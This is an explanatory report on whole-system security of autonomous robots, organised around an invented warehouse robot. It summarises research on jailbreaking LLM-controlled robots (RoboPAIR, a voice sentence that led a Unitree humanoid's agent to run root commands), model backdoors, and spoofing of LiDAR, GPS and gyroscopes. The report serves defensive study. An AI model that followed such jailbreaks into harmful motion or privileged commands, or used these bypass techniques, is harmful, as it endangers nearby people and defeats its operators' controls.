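# Security of autonomous robots as whole systems: sensors, computers, controls, integration and maintenance

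## What is an autonomous robot made of, and who can reach its parts?

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and moves, without a person steering each movement. *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model* (Moulard, Hortala and colleagues, 2019) defines a robotic system broadly, as one or more general-purpose computers connected to sensors, which record physical properties, or to actuators, which produce motion. Robot security is the study of how someone could misuse such a system and how to prevent it. Much of it comes from ordinary computer security, because many robots contain ordinary computers. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of humanoid robots, argues that Linux, networked robot software and remote updates expose these machines to weaknesses that older models of industrial security do not fully capture. Robots differ from office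 computers mainly in that their output is movement, often close to people.

In this report, the stack is the sensors, computers, software, AI model, controllers, motors and remote services that together produce a robot's behaviour. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed something into the stack, take something out or change it.

The running example is an invented warehouse robot made of real products. It has wheels and one arm, and it fetches boxes from shelves and brings them to people who pack them. It runs ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software. It also uses two ROS 2 packages, Nav2 for driving and ros2_control for operating the hardware. An AI model called a vision-language-action model directs the arm by turning camera images and instructions in words into movements. The robot belongs to a fleet, a group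 of robots that share a management service, software or credentials. The timings below are mostly defaults from the documentation, and a real installation would change many of them.

### One turn of the loop

The robot works in a closed loop in which it measures, decides, acts and measures the result. For example, it may be driving down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second when a person steps out five metres ahead.

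1. The laser scanner sends out a pulse of light and times the echo, which takes about 33 billionths of a second for the ten metres there and back. According to SICK's *NANS3-CAAZ30AN1* data sheet, the scanner covers 275 degrees and measures out to 40 metres. SICK's *nanoScan3 Tool* (2020) manual, for a scanner in the same family, puts one full sweep at 30 milliseconds (the table prints "mm", evidently a slip).

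2. A driver, the program that translates a device's signals, packs the sweep into a message. Middleware then carries the message to the other programs. In ROS 2 a program publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every program that subscribes to that topic receives a copy. ROS 2 commonly uses a standard called DDS (Data Distribution Service) for the delivery. The time this takes depends on how busy the computer and the network are.

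3. The navigation software marks the person on a costmap, a grid of the nearby floor in which each cell has a price for driving through it. It then picks a forward speed and a turning rate that follow the route and avoid the expensive cells. The default in Nav2's *Controller Server* documentation is 20 such decisions a second, one every 50 milliseconds, and the software will wait up to 0.3 seconds for a fresh map.

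4. A safety filter, software that alters commands it predicts will break a safety rule, checks the result. The one here is the program in Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* documentation, which normally skips the costmap and looks at the sensor data directly. If four or more laser points fall inside a stop zone, it halts the robot. It can also estimate the time to collision and slow the robot to keep that above two seconds, which at this speed means braking from about three metres away. If no zone triggers, the command Nav2 computed goes through unchanged.

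5. The robot's velocity now has to become wheel speeds, which is the job of ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller*. For forward speed *v*, turning rate *ω*, wheel separation *L* and wheel radius *r*, the right wheel must turn at (*v* + *ωL*/2)/*r* and the left at (*v* − *ωL*/2)/*r* radians per second. Driving straight at 1.5 metres per second on wheels of 10 centimetres' radius, both turn at 15 radians per second. The controller never measures *L* or *r*. They are calibration, stored values that relate raw readings and motor positions to true physical quantities.

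6. A faster loop passes the wheel speeds to the hardware. By default, ros2_control's *Controller Manager* reads the hardware, updates the controllers and writes new commands 100 times a second. It also cuts any command that exceeds the limits in the robot's description file down to the permitted value.

7. The motor drive, an electronic unit beside each motor, turns the command into current. The wheels turn, sensors on the axles report how far, and the software works out from this how the robot has moved. These lowest parts can run much faster than navigation does: an example configuration from ros2_control has one sensor reporting 1,000 times a second while the other hardware runs at 500.

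Low-level controllers carry out steps 5 to 7. They make the motors follow a commanded speed or position without information about the command's purpose. One sweep, one navigation cycle and one hardware cycle add up to 90 milliseconds, in which the robot travels about 14 centimetres. Computing and message delivery add more time, and a late map could add the 0.3 seconds, or another 45 centimetres. These figures are sums of default settings, and measurements on a real robot could be lower or higher. The AI model plays no part in the seven steps. It may have picked the box, but the driving software sets the robot's speed 20 times a second without input from the model.

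### Stopping, dispatching and updating

The scanner also performs a safety function, which is a function meant to prevent injury, such as an emergency stop or a speed limit near people. When something enters the scanner's protective field, which reaches three metres on the SICK model, the scanner switches off a dedicated pair of outputs, with a response time of 70 milliseconds. On the warehouse robot, wires connect those outputs to the motor drives' stop circuit, so the signal doesn't pass through Linux or ROS 2.

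Even this function depends on settings. In the SICK manual, the scanner must detect an object in two consecutive sweeps before it reacts, so that a single stray echo doesn't halt the machine. Keyence's *Specs Safety Laser Scanner SZ-V series* lists a range of 2 to 16 sweeps, with response times from 80 milliseconds to 1.4 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel 12 centimetres before the scanner sends the stop signal at the shortest response time, and more than two metres at the longest.

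The software filter in step 4 looks similar but gives a much weaker guarantee. Nav2's documentation states that the program runs on the ordinary processor with any kind of sensor, and so provides no hard real-time safety certification. The filter also halts the robot when sensor data stops arriving, but by default it allows two seconds without data, during which the robot would travel three metres at this speed. The documentation's example shortens the limit to 0.2 seconds for the laser.

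*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots with learned intelligence, recommends designing stop functions to keep working even after an attacker takes over the main controller. The wired stop can meet that standard, but the software filter can't because it runs on the computer that the attacker would control.

Other parts of the stack are outside the robot. A fleet service assigns jobs, tracks where each robot is and collects its logs, usually from a remote server. Over-the-air updates deliver new software through the network, so nobody has to visit each machine. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that run on large AI models, counts this outside infrastructure as one of a robot's seven basic components, alongside perception and planning. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, in a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, point out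 that shutting down or reconfiguring a deployed fleet may require physical visits to many sites, but a permanent connection for control and updates is itself a security risk.

### Four layers

Feng and colleagues divide an autonomous robot system into four layers. Layer 1, physical interaction, contains the sensors, actuators, power supply and low-level signalling. Layer 2 contains the operating system, drivers, communication buses and middleware. Layer 3 contains the algorithms that interpret, plan and control, including any AI model. Layer 4 is the cloud and data side, which covers updates, training and the data exchanged between the fleet and its servers. Device drivers and buses connect the first two layers, middleware topics connect the second and third, and networks and remote interfaces connect the third and fourth.

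Applied to the warehouse robot, the scheme looks like this:

| | Layer 1: physical | Layer 2: system and middleware | Layer 3: algorithms | Layer 4: cloud and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | scanner, cameras, axle sensors | their drivers | costmap, object recognition | recordings sent to servers |
| Computers | boards, chips, power | Linux, ROS 2 | navigation software, AI model | fleet and update servers |
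| Controls | motors, drives, brakes | command bus to the drives | speed and wheel calculations | job dispatch |
| Integration | mounting and wiring | matching message formats | agreeing on positions and units | linking accounts and services |
| Maintenance | replacing a wheel | updating a driver | recalibrating the scanner | remote diagnosis, update delivery |

Unlike sensors, computers and controls, integration and maintenance are activities, and the people who do them have to work across every layer. Someone who replaces a worn wheel with a slightly larger one works in Layer 1, but makes the wheel radius stored in Layer 3 incorrect.

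Some placements are debatable. The ros2_control software does calculations that belong in Layer 3 but communicates with hardware through Layer 2, and Feng and colleagues call the boundaries logical rather than fixed. They also don't claim that their scheme is better than the alternatives. Surve and colleagues use seven layers, from hardware to human-robot interaction. Gong and colleagues use four (AI model, robot, supporting services and governance) and file each risk under the layer where it enters, wherever the harm appears. The scheme of Feng and colleagues suits whole-robot security because it gives the operating system and the middleware a layer of their own, and these are easy to overlook when focusing on the AI model.

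### Accidents and attacks

Safety traditionally deals with accidents and faults, and security with deliberate attacks. Chinese uses a single word for both, as Feng and colleagues note, and the two 2026 reviews also blur the distinction. Feng and colleagues include attacks in a broad definition of safety, while Gong and colleagues treat physical safety problems as a consequence of security and privacy failures.

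Faults are worth distinguishing from attacks because an engineer can estimate how often a part will fail from the failure rate of similar parts, while an attacker chooses the moment. Two independent sensors will rarely break in the same minute by chance, so a second sensor is a strong protection against faults, but an attacker who wants both to fail can attack both.

Accidents and attacks can affect a robot in the same way. A false obstacle in the laser data may come from a malicious laser pulse or an unlucky reflection, and the robot brakes the same way in both cases. An unstable motor may have worn parts, or someone may have altered its controller settings. Moulard and colleagues give a user's accidental misconfiguration and an attacker's unauthorised change of settings the same risk score, the highest on their scale. An attacker can also exploit safety features. Because the software filter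 halts the robot when laser data stops arriving, anyone who can block that data can stop the robot in the middle of an aisle.

### Who can reach what

A CVE (short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public identifier for a disclosed security flaw, which lets makers, operators and researchers know they are discussing the same one. A product without any CVEs may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws. Root access is full administrative control of a computer. Anyone who has it on the robot's main computer can read, replace or stop nearly any program in steps 2 to 6, and edit the files those programs rely on. The command limits in step 6 come from a description file, and Moulard and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises the file system could remove them.

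Attackers differ in how many of a robot's parts they can reach. A passer-by without a password or network connection can still stand in front of the sensors, hold up a printed sign, shine a light or leave an object on the floor. If the robot is unattended and has an exposed USB port, they can also plug in a device.

An ordinary user is allowed to give the robot instructions, by voice or on a tablet, and does not need to break into it to try to make it do something its owner would forbid.

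Someone on the local network might be an employee, a visitor on badly separated Wi-Fi or an intruder controlling an office computer. If the middleware does not check identities, this person can publish velocity commands as if they came from the navigation software. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) draws on a 2020 survey of industrial ROS users. They focused their protection on the network's outer edge, which does little against someone already inside it. In 44% of cases, respondents expected a disruption to affect more than five robots, and the thesis adds that the middleware could spread malware from one robot to the next. The survey is old and self-reported, so the percentage is at best a rough indication.

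A remote user logs in to the fleet service with their own password or a stolen one. Moulard and colleagues classify people partly by whether they are physically near the robot, since that determines whether it could hurt them. The remote user is too far away to be hurt and may command dozens of robots at once.

A maintenance technician can take the covers off and has access to administration tools, calibration and the debug connectors that makers put on circuit boards for diagnosis. Feng and colleagues warn that if the maker left those connectors unlocked, a person with a suitable probe can halt the processor, read its memory and silently change the limits on the motors. Moulard and colleagues list six kinds of actor around a robot but do not include a maintenance technician. The closest is a "power user" with administrative access.

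A supplier can attack a robot without ever visiting the warehouse. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows a person, driving faster the further away the person is, and relies on another company's tracking software. If that company makes the software report that a nearby person is far away, the robot accelerates into them. The operator installed the software willingly, and the company's other customers all have it too.

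Unlike the other attackers, a state is distinguished more by its resources than by its access. It could recruit the technician, steal the account or pressure the supplier, and it can wait. Moulard and colleagues also leave states off their list. Attacks through the supplier are probably the hardest to rule out, because altered chips can stay dormant until a particular trigger arrives, and Feng and colleagues note that ordinary functional testing has great difficulty finding them.

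## Why does securing the AI model not secure the robot?

Most of the attackers above could change what the warehouse robot does without touching its AI model, but security work has concentrated on the model. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that discussion of AI-driven robots is overwhelmingly about malicious prompts and neglects the robots' wireless links, accounts and circuit boards.

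A robot's action can be written as *C*(*M*(*S*(*w*))), where *w* is the true state of the world, *S* is everything that turns the world into data, *M* is the model, and *C* is everything that turns the model's output into movement. By securing the model, a maker can show at best that *M*(*x*) is a sensible answer to any input *x*. The people near the robot need its action to be a sensible response to *w*. This also requires *S*(*w*) to match the world and *C* to carry out the model's commands, and testing the model alone cannot establish either.

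If the maker judges whether the model's output is sensible by its words, it can approve a sentence that makes the robot move in a way that hurts someone.

### A faultless model in the warehouse

The warehouse robot's model directs only the arm. Suppose the maker also gives the model the distance to the nearest obstacle and has it decide whether the robot may keep driving. Suppose too that the model always gives the right answer for the input it receives.

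A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second is two metres from a person, but an attacker has changed its distance reading to six metres. The model lets the robot proceed because six metres would give it four seconds. That decision is correct for the input, but the robot reaches the person in 1.3 seconds. Nav2's software filter would fail in the same way if it used the same data. It would start braking at a reading of three metres, but if the reading stays four metres too high, the robot gets that reading one metre past where the person was standing. More training wouldn't help, because nothing in the input distinguishes a false six metres from a true one. A camera could supply a second estimate, but the outcome would then depend on whether the attacker had compromised the camera too.

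The robot can still hit the person when the reading is true. The model detects a person two metres away and commands a stop, but an attacker with root access has altered the wheel controller so that it ignores the command and keeps both wheels turning at 15 radians per second. The robot again reaches the person in 1.3 seconds. The altered controller can also report a wheel speed of zero, so the model's next input shows that the robot has already stopped. The scanner's wired stop might still halt the robot in either case, provided the attacker hasn't spoofed the scanner itself.

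A harmless instruction can lead to a dangerous movement even without an intruder. "Hand this box to the packer" does not specify the speed, the path or the position of the packer's head. A five-kilogram box moving at 0.25 metres per second carries about 0.16 joules of kinetic energy. At two metres per second it carries 10 joules, 64 times as much, and a filter that reads only the sentence cannot distinguish the two deliveries. Feng and colleagues make the general point that text-based guardrails do not verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings. They recommend checking the proposed action against those limits as well as checking the wording. This is sensible, but such a check needs the packer's position, so it also depends on the sensors.

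### What attacks on the model add

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran et al., 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, which it describes as the first algorithm for jailbreaking robots controlled by such models.

Robey and colleagues started from PAIR, an existing method that uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a third model scores the answer from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a jailbreak). The attacking model then uses the score to improve the prompt. PAIR works well on chatbots but badly on robots, because its prompts tend to request information rather than action, and any code it obtains often calls functions that the robot doesn't have. They therefore gave the attacking model a list of the robot's real commands and some examples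 of harmful actions. They also added a fourth model to score whether the robot could run the resulting code. The loop ends when both scores are high enough or, in the experiments, after ten rounds. The prompts are in ordinary language, so an attacker can say them aloud to a robot that takes only voice commands.

The team tried this on three systems with different levels of access:

- Dolphins, a self-driving language model from NVIDIA, whose internals are public.
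- The Jackal, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics. It used GPT-4o as a planner, and the attacker had no access to the controllers below it.
- The Unitree Go2, a commercial robot dog with GPT-3.5 built in, which the attacker could reach only by voice.

The systems refused when asked directly to deliver a bomb, spy on people or run into them. Attacks with RoboPAIR often had a 100% success rate, and *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, from Penn's ASSET Center, reports 100% for all three systems within days. Several simpler methods also worked, such as asking again with fewer details after a refusal.

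These experiments showed that a refusal learned for chat can fail when the output is a movement, but the success rates are limited evidence. The team tested Dolphins by showing it seven short video clips and asking for dangerous driving plans, not by having it drive a car. The algorithm itself judged success by two scores from language models, which are weaker evidence than a completed physical action. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also old models now, so the rates do not measure what a current robot would do.

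The warehouse arm raises a different problem because its vision-language-action model produces movements directly, so there may be no output text for a filter to check. An attacker can also manipulate the camera image instead of the instruction. In their review of earlier work, Huang and colleagues list attacks that use adversarial images, misleading cues in the surroundings and corrupted data about the robot's own state. An adversarial image contains a pattern computed so that a small change in the picture produces a large change in the model's output. In a warehouse, the pattern could be a printed label on a box.

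The review also covers backdoors, in which an attacker plants a trigger in the training data, the prompt or the task description, and the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Acceptance tests would probably miss a backdoor, since the testers have no reason to show the robot the object that triggers it. The works reviewed include two 2025 papers on vision-language-action models. *BadVLA*, by Zhou, Tie and colleagues, covers backdoors, and a paper by Wang, Han and colleagues covers the models' weakness to adversarial inputs.

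Huang and colleagues give no success rates for these attacks on physical robots. A rate from simulation would not establish how well they work there, because a printed pattern has to keep working as the arm moves, the camera angle changes and the light varies. The closed loop could help the defender, because the model gets a new image after each movement and may correct its error, but one bad movement next to a person could still injure them.

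### Ten flaws in one robot dog

Huang and colleagues, who criticize others for neglecting the robot as a whole, then examined the whole Unitree Go2, the robot dog that Robey and colleagues had jailbroken by voice. They published the results in December 2025 as the robot's "Ten Deadly Sins". They divide the robot into three layers, which don't quite match the four that Feng and colleagues use.

| Layer | What they tested | What they found |
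|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control modules | Bluetooth and Wi-Fi set-up, the live control channel, cameras and other sensors, motors | one encryption key for every Go2; an identical opening handshake every time; recoverable Wi-Fi passwords; a phone app that accepts any server as genuine; a factory password for remote login |
| Core components | phone app, onboard computers, cloud accounts, prompts in more than one language | a model that drops its restrictions in Chinese; a phone app that relays commands from any other app on the phone; a way to claim a robot that has no registered owner; a way to remove its rightful owner |
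| Expansion interfaces | USB and debug ports | a USB mode that lets anyone read and overwrite the robot's software |

Only the Chinese-language flaw is in the model, and it is one of the less alarming flaws. The robot refused certain requests in English but responded with role-play and insults when they were made in Chinese. The paper's example involves only speech. Huang and colleagues argue that the same weakness could lead to unsafe motion where speech controls the robot, which is plausible, but they don't demonstrate it.

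Anyone on the same Wi-Fi who knows the factory password can log in to the robot's Linux system, and the robot never requires its owner to change it. Once logged in, an attacker can replace the control programs or switch off safety software. An attacker can also move the robot without logging in, because the relay in the phone app accepts movement commands from another app on the phone and passes them to the robot with no further check. Neither attack requires manipulating the model, and the same was true of the altered wheel controller in the warehouse, but here the attacker doesn't have to wait for the model to give an order.

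The nine-out-of-ten figure does not measure where the danger is. Several of the flaws, including the recoverable Wi-Fi passwords and the easy claiming of an unowned robot, stem from the shared key, so another team might have counted five or six. The paper is also inconsistent about the factory password, which its summary of the layer replaces with an unsafe Wi-Fi setting. It lists physical tests of the sensors and malformed commands to the motors among its methods but reports no findings from them, so it does not show how the Go2 responds to a false distance reading.

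Not all ten flaws were new, although Huang and colleagues claim they were. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) had already reported that the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre had found a way to attack the Go2 and other Unitree robots through their Bluetooth set-up.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to warehouse robots. The Go2 is a relatively cheap robot that many people buy for research and teaching. In *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025), the robotics engineer Lin Yipei explains that makers often leave remote login and low-level control open on such machines to make debugging easier. Makers of mature products, such as cars, usually turn these functions off. An industrial robot may therefore have fewer flaws of this type, but its buyer would have to check.

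### From a spoken sentence to root access

In the attacks described so far, the intruder either exploited the AI model or bypassed it. Researchers at DARKNAVY, a security company in Singapore and Shanghai, combined the two approaches in an attack on a Unitree humanoid robot in late 2025.

The best account of the method comes from the researchers themselves. Qu, in *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk he gave with Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao at that year's Chaos Communication Congress, describes jailbreaking the robot's AI agent with a single spoken or typed sentence. An agent here is a language model that can run commands as well as answer. According to heise's *39C3*, the robot was a G1, which uses ChatGPT to turn voice commands into actions, and the researchers' sentences induced it to run system commands with root privileges. The attack worked in this order:

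1. The attacker speaks a sentence that the model treats as a legitimate instruction.
2. The model produces a command for the operating system, where the designers expected something like a request to wave.
3. The robot runs the command with root privileges.
4. The attacker now has root access and no longer needs the model.

For this to happen, the model had to accept the sentence, and the software around it had to let a voice assistant act as the computer's administrator. A more robust model might have rejected the sentence. Tighter permissions, which are a matter of ordinary computer security, would have limited the damage even if the model had failed.

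The team also hijacked a robot on stage at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. The fullest description is second-hand, in Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025). In this account, Qu and Xu took over an internet-connected Unitree humanoid by voice and used it to infect a second, offline robot in less than three minutes. The hijacked robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. According to the blog, the infection spread by NFC, the short-range radio used in payment cards. This may be a translation error, since Qu lists Bluetooth, LoRa and Wi-Fi as the local wireless routes and doesn't mention NFC.

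GEEKCON (2025) confirms that Qu and Xu received a special award for remotely hijacking robots through several previously unknown flaws. It doesn't mention the voice command, and DARKNAVY, which employs Qu and Xu, also organises the competition. Some outside evidence for the takeover, though not for the voice command, comes from Qiao, a reporter for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, who watched Qu take control of a Unitree humanoid in December 2025. After about a minute, the robot stopped responding to its remote control. It then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

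Xiao told Yicai that the attacker in this hack first gains control remotely, then bypasses the official controller and drives the motors directly. At that point, the model's training about harming people has no effect, because the model isn't choosing the movements.

### The case for the model

Encryption and identity checks can confirm that a command came from the model and wasn't altered on the way, but not that the model should have given it. If someone manipulates the model, a robot with secure software, untampered sensors and working controllers will carry out the wrong command precisely. In the Jackal experiment, for example, the robot's mapping and control software contained no learned parts, and the attacker couldn't reach that software or any output filter. The jailbroken planner could still issue harmful instructions through the robot's normal commands.

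This matters more as models take over more of the movement. Feng and colleagues report that end-to-end models, which go from sensor data to action without separate hand-written stages, now drive high-level behaviour. When the warehouse robot drives, a costmap, a software filter and a set of speed limits come between a bad decision and the wheels. But the arm's model produces movements itself, and Nav2's filter has no control over the arm. Each time a maker replaces a hand-written stage with a model, the robot loses a place where another program could have caught an error.

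In Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET argues that emergency stops, collision avoidance and operating limits should follow fixed rules, and that the model should control the robot only within those rules. He also says that attackers rarely enter through the machine itself, and that stolen passwords, fleet software and update channels are easier ways in. ESET sells protection against such attacks, and the article gives no data on attacks against robots to support his claim about how attackers get in. The DARKNAVY attack is a counterexample, because it started with a sentence spoken to the robot.

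Fixed rules can stop a robot's arm from moving too fast or entering a forbidden area, but they are much less useful against a permitted movement with a bad purpose, such as placing a heavy box on the edge of a high shelf, where it may later fall on someone.

How much a better model helps depends on the attacker's other ways in. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that an attacker has five independent routes, one of them through the model, and each has a 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. A perfect model would reduce that to 34%. If the route through the model works half the time, the overall chance is 67%, and a perfect model would still reduce it to 34%. Work on the model therefore helps far more when the model is the weak point, but it never removes the risk from the other four routes. Someone on a Go2's Wi-Fi who knew the unchanged factory password was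 almost certain to get in, so perfecting the model would have made almost no difference.

Real attack routes aren't independent, either. DARKNAVY went from the model into the operating system, and an attacker can also go the other way. If the model is a file on the robot's own computer, someone with root access can replace it and so remove whatever resistance to manipulation the maker trained into it.

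## How can a robot's sensors be made to report something false?

An attacker can make a robot's sensors report something false without tampering with any data inside the robot. Encryption and digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, don't prevent this because they protect only existing data. Light, sound and radio waves reach a sensor before it has produced any. If an attacker's laser pulse enters the warehouse robot's scanner, the scanner times it, computes a distance and passes that to the navigation software. Even if the maker encrypted and signed the number perfectly, the software would receive an authentic message with a wrong distance in it. Surve and colleagues found that the sensor attacks in their review, whether on laser scanners or cameras, targeted the point where a physical measurement becomes digital data.

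Makers can protect some sensors better than others. A laser scanner measures light that it sent out itself, so its maker can mark the pulses and have the scanner ignore unmarked light. The operator of a satellite navigation system could similarly sign its radio signals. This doesn't work for cameras or motion sensors, because they record whatever light or movement reaches them and there is no sender who could add a mark. Even with marks, an attacker can capture a genuine signal and resend it slightly later, which changes the measured distance because scanners and satellite receivers both calculate distance from arrival times.

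### False satellite positions

A GPS receiver calculates its distance from several satellites by measuring how long their signals took to arrive, and combines the distances into a position. Radio waves travel about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so tiny timing changes move the position by metres. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) points out that civilian GPS signals carry no authentication. An attacker can therefore transmit imitation signals stronger than the real ones. The receiver locks onto them, and the attacker controls the position it calculates.

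Spoofing also happens outside laboratories. Shen and colleagues cite a year-long investigation that counted 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessel systems in Russia since 2016. Their drone and Tesla examples, however, are demonstrations, and the count doesn't establish how often a ship went off course. In 2025, Surve and colleagues knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack of any kind on humanoid robots. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because an operator may not be able to distinguish spoofing from bad reception.

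GPS is of little use to the warehouse robot because roofs and walls weaken the signals. The robot would become vulnerable to false GPS signals if its owner also had it use GPS to cross the yard between two buildings.

### False and missing laser returns

The robot's laser scanner is a type of LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor. It calculates the distance to an object as *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the time between the pulse and its echo. To make a person two metres away appear six metres away, as in the earlier example, an attacker must send a false echo that arrives about 27 billionths of a second after the true one and is strong enough to replace it. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* that the sensor accepts the false signal because it arrives through the same physical channel as the real one.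 They trace the attack to Petit and colleagues, who retransmitted LiDAR pulses from another location to create false points. Shin and colleagues later learned to control where the points appeared, even very close to the victim.

An attacker can make a sensor report an object that isn't there or miss one that is. A false wall makes the robot brake, which can cause a collision from behind. Hiding a person is usually worse because the planner receives no data that would make it slow down. It can also be easier, because a rapid stream of pulses can mask the real echoes with noise even if the attacker doesn't know where the LiDAR is scanning at each moment. Creating a convincing false wall requires that knowledge.

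Most early experiments took place within 15 metres, against targets that stood still or moved at walking pace. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested the attack on a private road in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025). Their roadside device uses an infrared camera to find a LiDAR, turns to follow it and fires at it. In the main test, a pedestrian stood ten metres from the device and two metres to the side of the lane. A car with a LiDAR on its roof approached at speeds from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour, four times at each speed.

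| Test | Movement | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding points from two LiDARs that mark their pulses | none | device 2 m from the LiDAR | 96% and 100% of points in the target area disappeared |
| Hiding a pedestrian from a Livox Horizon LiDAR | human driver, up to 60 km/h | attack from about 110 m | at least 96% success until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian |
| Hiding a pedestrian from a Hesai AT128, which marks its pulses | human driver, up to 60 km/h | attack from about 110 m | at 60 km/h, 100% success beyond 40 m, 87% at 30–40 m and 50% at 20–30 m |
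| Hiding an inflatable car | Autoware self-driving software, 5 km/h | start 40 m from the device | the vehicle drove into the inflatable car |
| Adding a false wall | Autoware, 15 km/h | start 40 m from the device | the vehicle stopped and stayed there |

A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs about 20 metres to brake, plus the distance it covers before it starts braking. If its software first detects a pedestrian 20 metres away, the car cannot stop in time.

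The 50% figure for the AT128 is weak evidence that the attack worked at that distance. The detection software found the pedestrian in only 49% of measurements there without an attack, so it would have missed about half of them anyway. Between 30 and 40 metres, it found the pedestrian 53% of the time without an attack, and the attack succeeded 87% of the time, so the attack did have an effect in that range. The Horizon result is much stronger evidence, because its software always found the pedestrian between 10 and 40 metres without an attack.

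No test used a self-driving vehicle at high speed. A person drove the fast car, and the self-driving vehicle moved slowly and used an older LiDAR with a predictable scan pattern. Sato and colleagues think an attacker could very likely cause a crash at high speed, and their results make that plausible. But the road was straight and flat, and they knew the LiDAR's height in advance.

Newer LiDARs randomise the timing of their pulses, which stops attacks that create false walls by predicting the scan. Marking the pulses, known as pulse fingerprinting, makes it harder to hide objects, but an older attack still defeated one model that uses it, the Livox Mid-360. Makers introduced both features to keep LiDARs from interfering with each other. They can strengthen the marks only so far, because doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Sato and colleagues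 also recommend detecting the distinctive noise that hiding attacks leave in the data and slowing down when it appears.

### Losing one's place

False laser data can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by scan matching, in which software shifts and rotates the latest scan until it fits a map or earlier scans. In a long warehouse aisle, the shelves on both sides fix the robot's sideways position well, but only the end wall and a few irregular features show how far along the aisle it has driven. An attacker can shift the robot's estimated position along the aisle by altering only those features in the scan.

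Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2025), in *SLAMSpoof*, developed a score for finding such weak places on a route. In simulation, using the score to place the attacking laser produced errors 12.6 to 15.4 times as large as placing it at random. They then attacked a ground robot outdoors from up to 50 metres away. Hiding points produced position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres in three common localisation programs, while adding false points produced errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. The simulations had predicted larger errors from adding points, but they did not account for the fact that the real device could inject points into only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers.

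These are large errors for a robot in an aisle, but the tested robot used LiDAR alone to locate itself. The team had also limited the sensor's range to 50 metres so that some parts of the route would be more vulnerable than others. Nagata and colleagues suggest that a motion sensor might have reduced the errors. Neither they nor Sato and colleagues attacked a safety scanner like the SICK model, so their results don't show whether the warehouse robot's wired stop would fail.

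Some attacks on LiDAR use a mirror instead of a laser. The scanner calculates distance as if light travels out and back along a straight line, so an object reflected in a mirror appears to be behind the mirror. A mirror angled towards empty space may send back no echo, and the scanner then misses whatever the mirror covers. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) examines both effects and reproduces the resulting driving errors with Autoware in a simulator. Marking the pulses doesn't prevent these attacks, because the light the scanner receives is its own.

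Electromagnetic interference can also falsify a sensor's readings. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) reports that it can affect a LiDAR's light-receiving circuits, internal monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in devices that have passed strict interference tests.

### Sound that looks like movement

A gyroscope measures how fast a robot is turning. In the small, cheap kind used in drones, a tiny mass vibrates constantly inside a chip. When the chip turns, the mass moves off its usual path, and the chip converts the size of that shift into a turning rate. Sound at the structure's natural frequency can also shake it, making the chip report turning that isn't happening.

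The best-known early experiment is in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), by Son, Shin and colleagues. They placed an ordinary speaker ten centimetres above each of 15 types of gyroscope in an echo-free chamber, and seven types resonated. They then tested two drones with vulnerable gyroscopes. One lost control and crashed in all 20 trials, but the other did not, so having a vulnerable gyroscope evidently doesn't mean a drone will crash.

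The team also attacked from very short range. Discover's *sound can knock drones out of the air* reports that they attached speakers directly to the drones, and that a 140-decibel sound could bring one down from about 40 metres, though nobody had tested that estimate. In open air, the sound pressure from a small speaker is inversely proportional to distance, so moving it from ten centimetres to ten metres away leaves about a hundredth of the pressure.

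Later attackers gained finer control. Feng and colleagues describe shaped sounds that produce steady false readings, which can influence a machine's speed or turning rate as well as disrupt it. A wheeled robot could lose its way, though it wouldn't fall over. If it relied on the gyroscope alone for direction, a false turn of one degree per second would put its estimated position 1.3 metres to one side of its true position after ten seconds of driving straight at 1.5 metres per second.

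Foam around the gyroscope is a cheap defence. In *Un-Rocking Drones*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2023) note that shielding, new circuits and changes to the chip's sampling rate all require hardware modifications, so an owner can't easily apply them to a robot already in use. They work instead on recovering the correct readings during an attack.

### Altered scenes

A robot can be misled even when its camera measures light accurately. If someone projects a traffic sign onto a wall, the software may mistake the image for a real sign. *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, describes an experiment in which a vehicle interpreted projected signs as real ones. The attacker can then switch off the projector, leaving nothing at the scene for an investigator to find.

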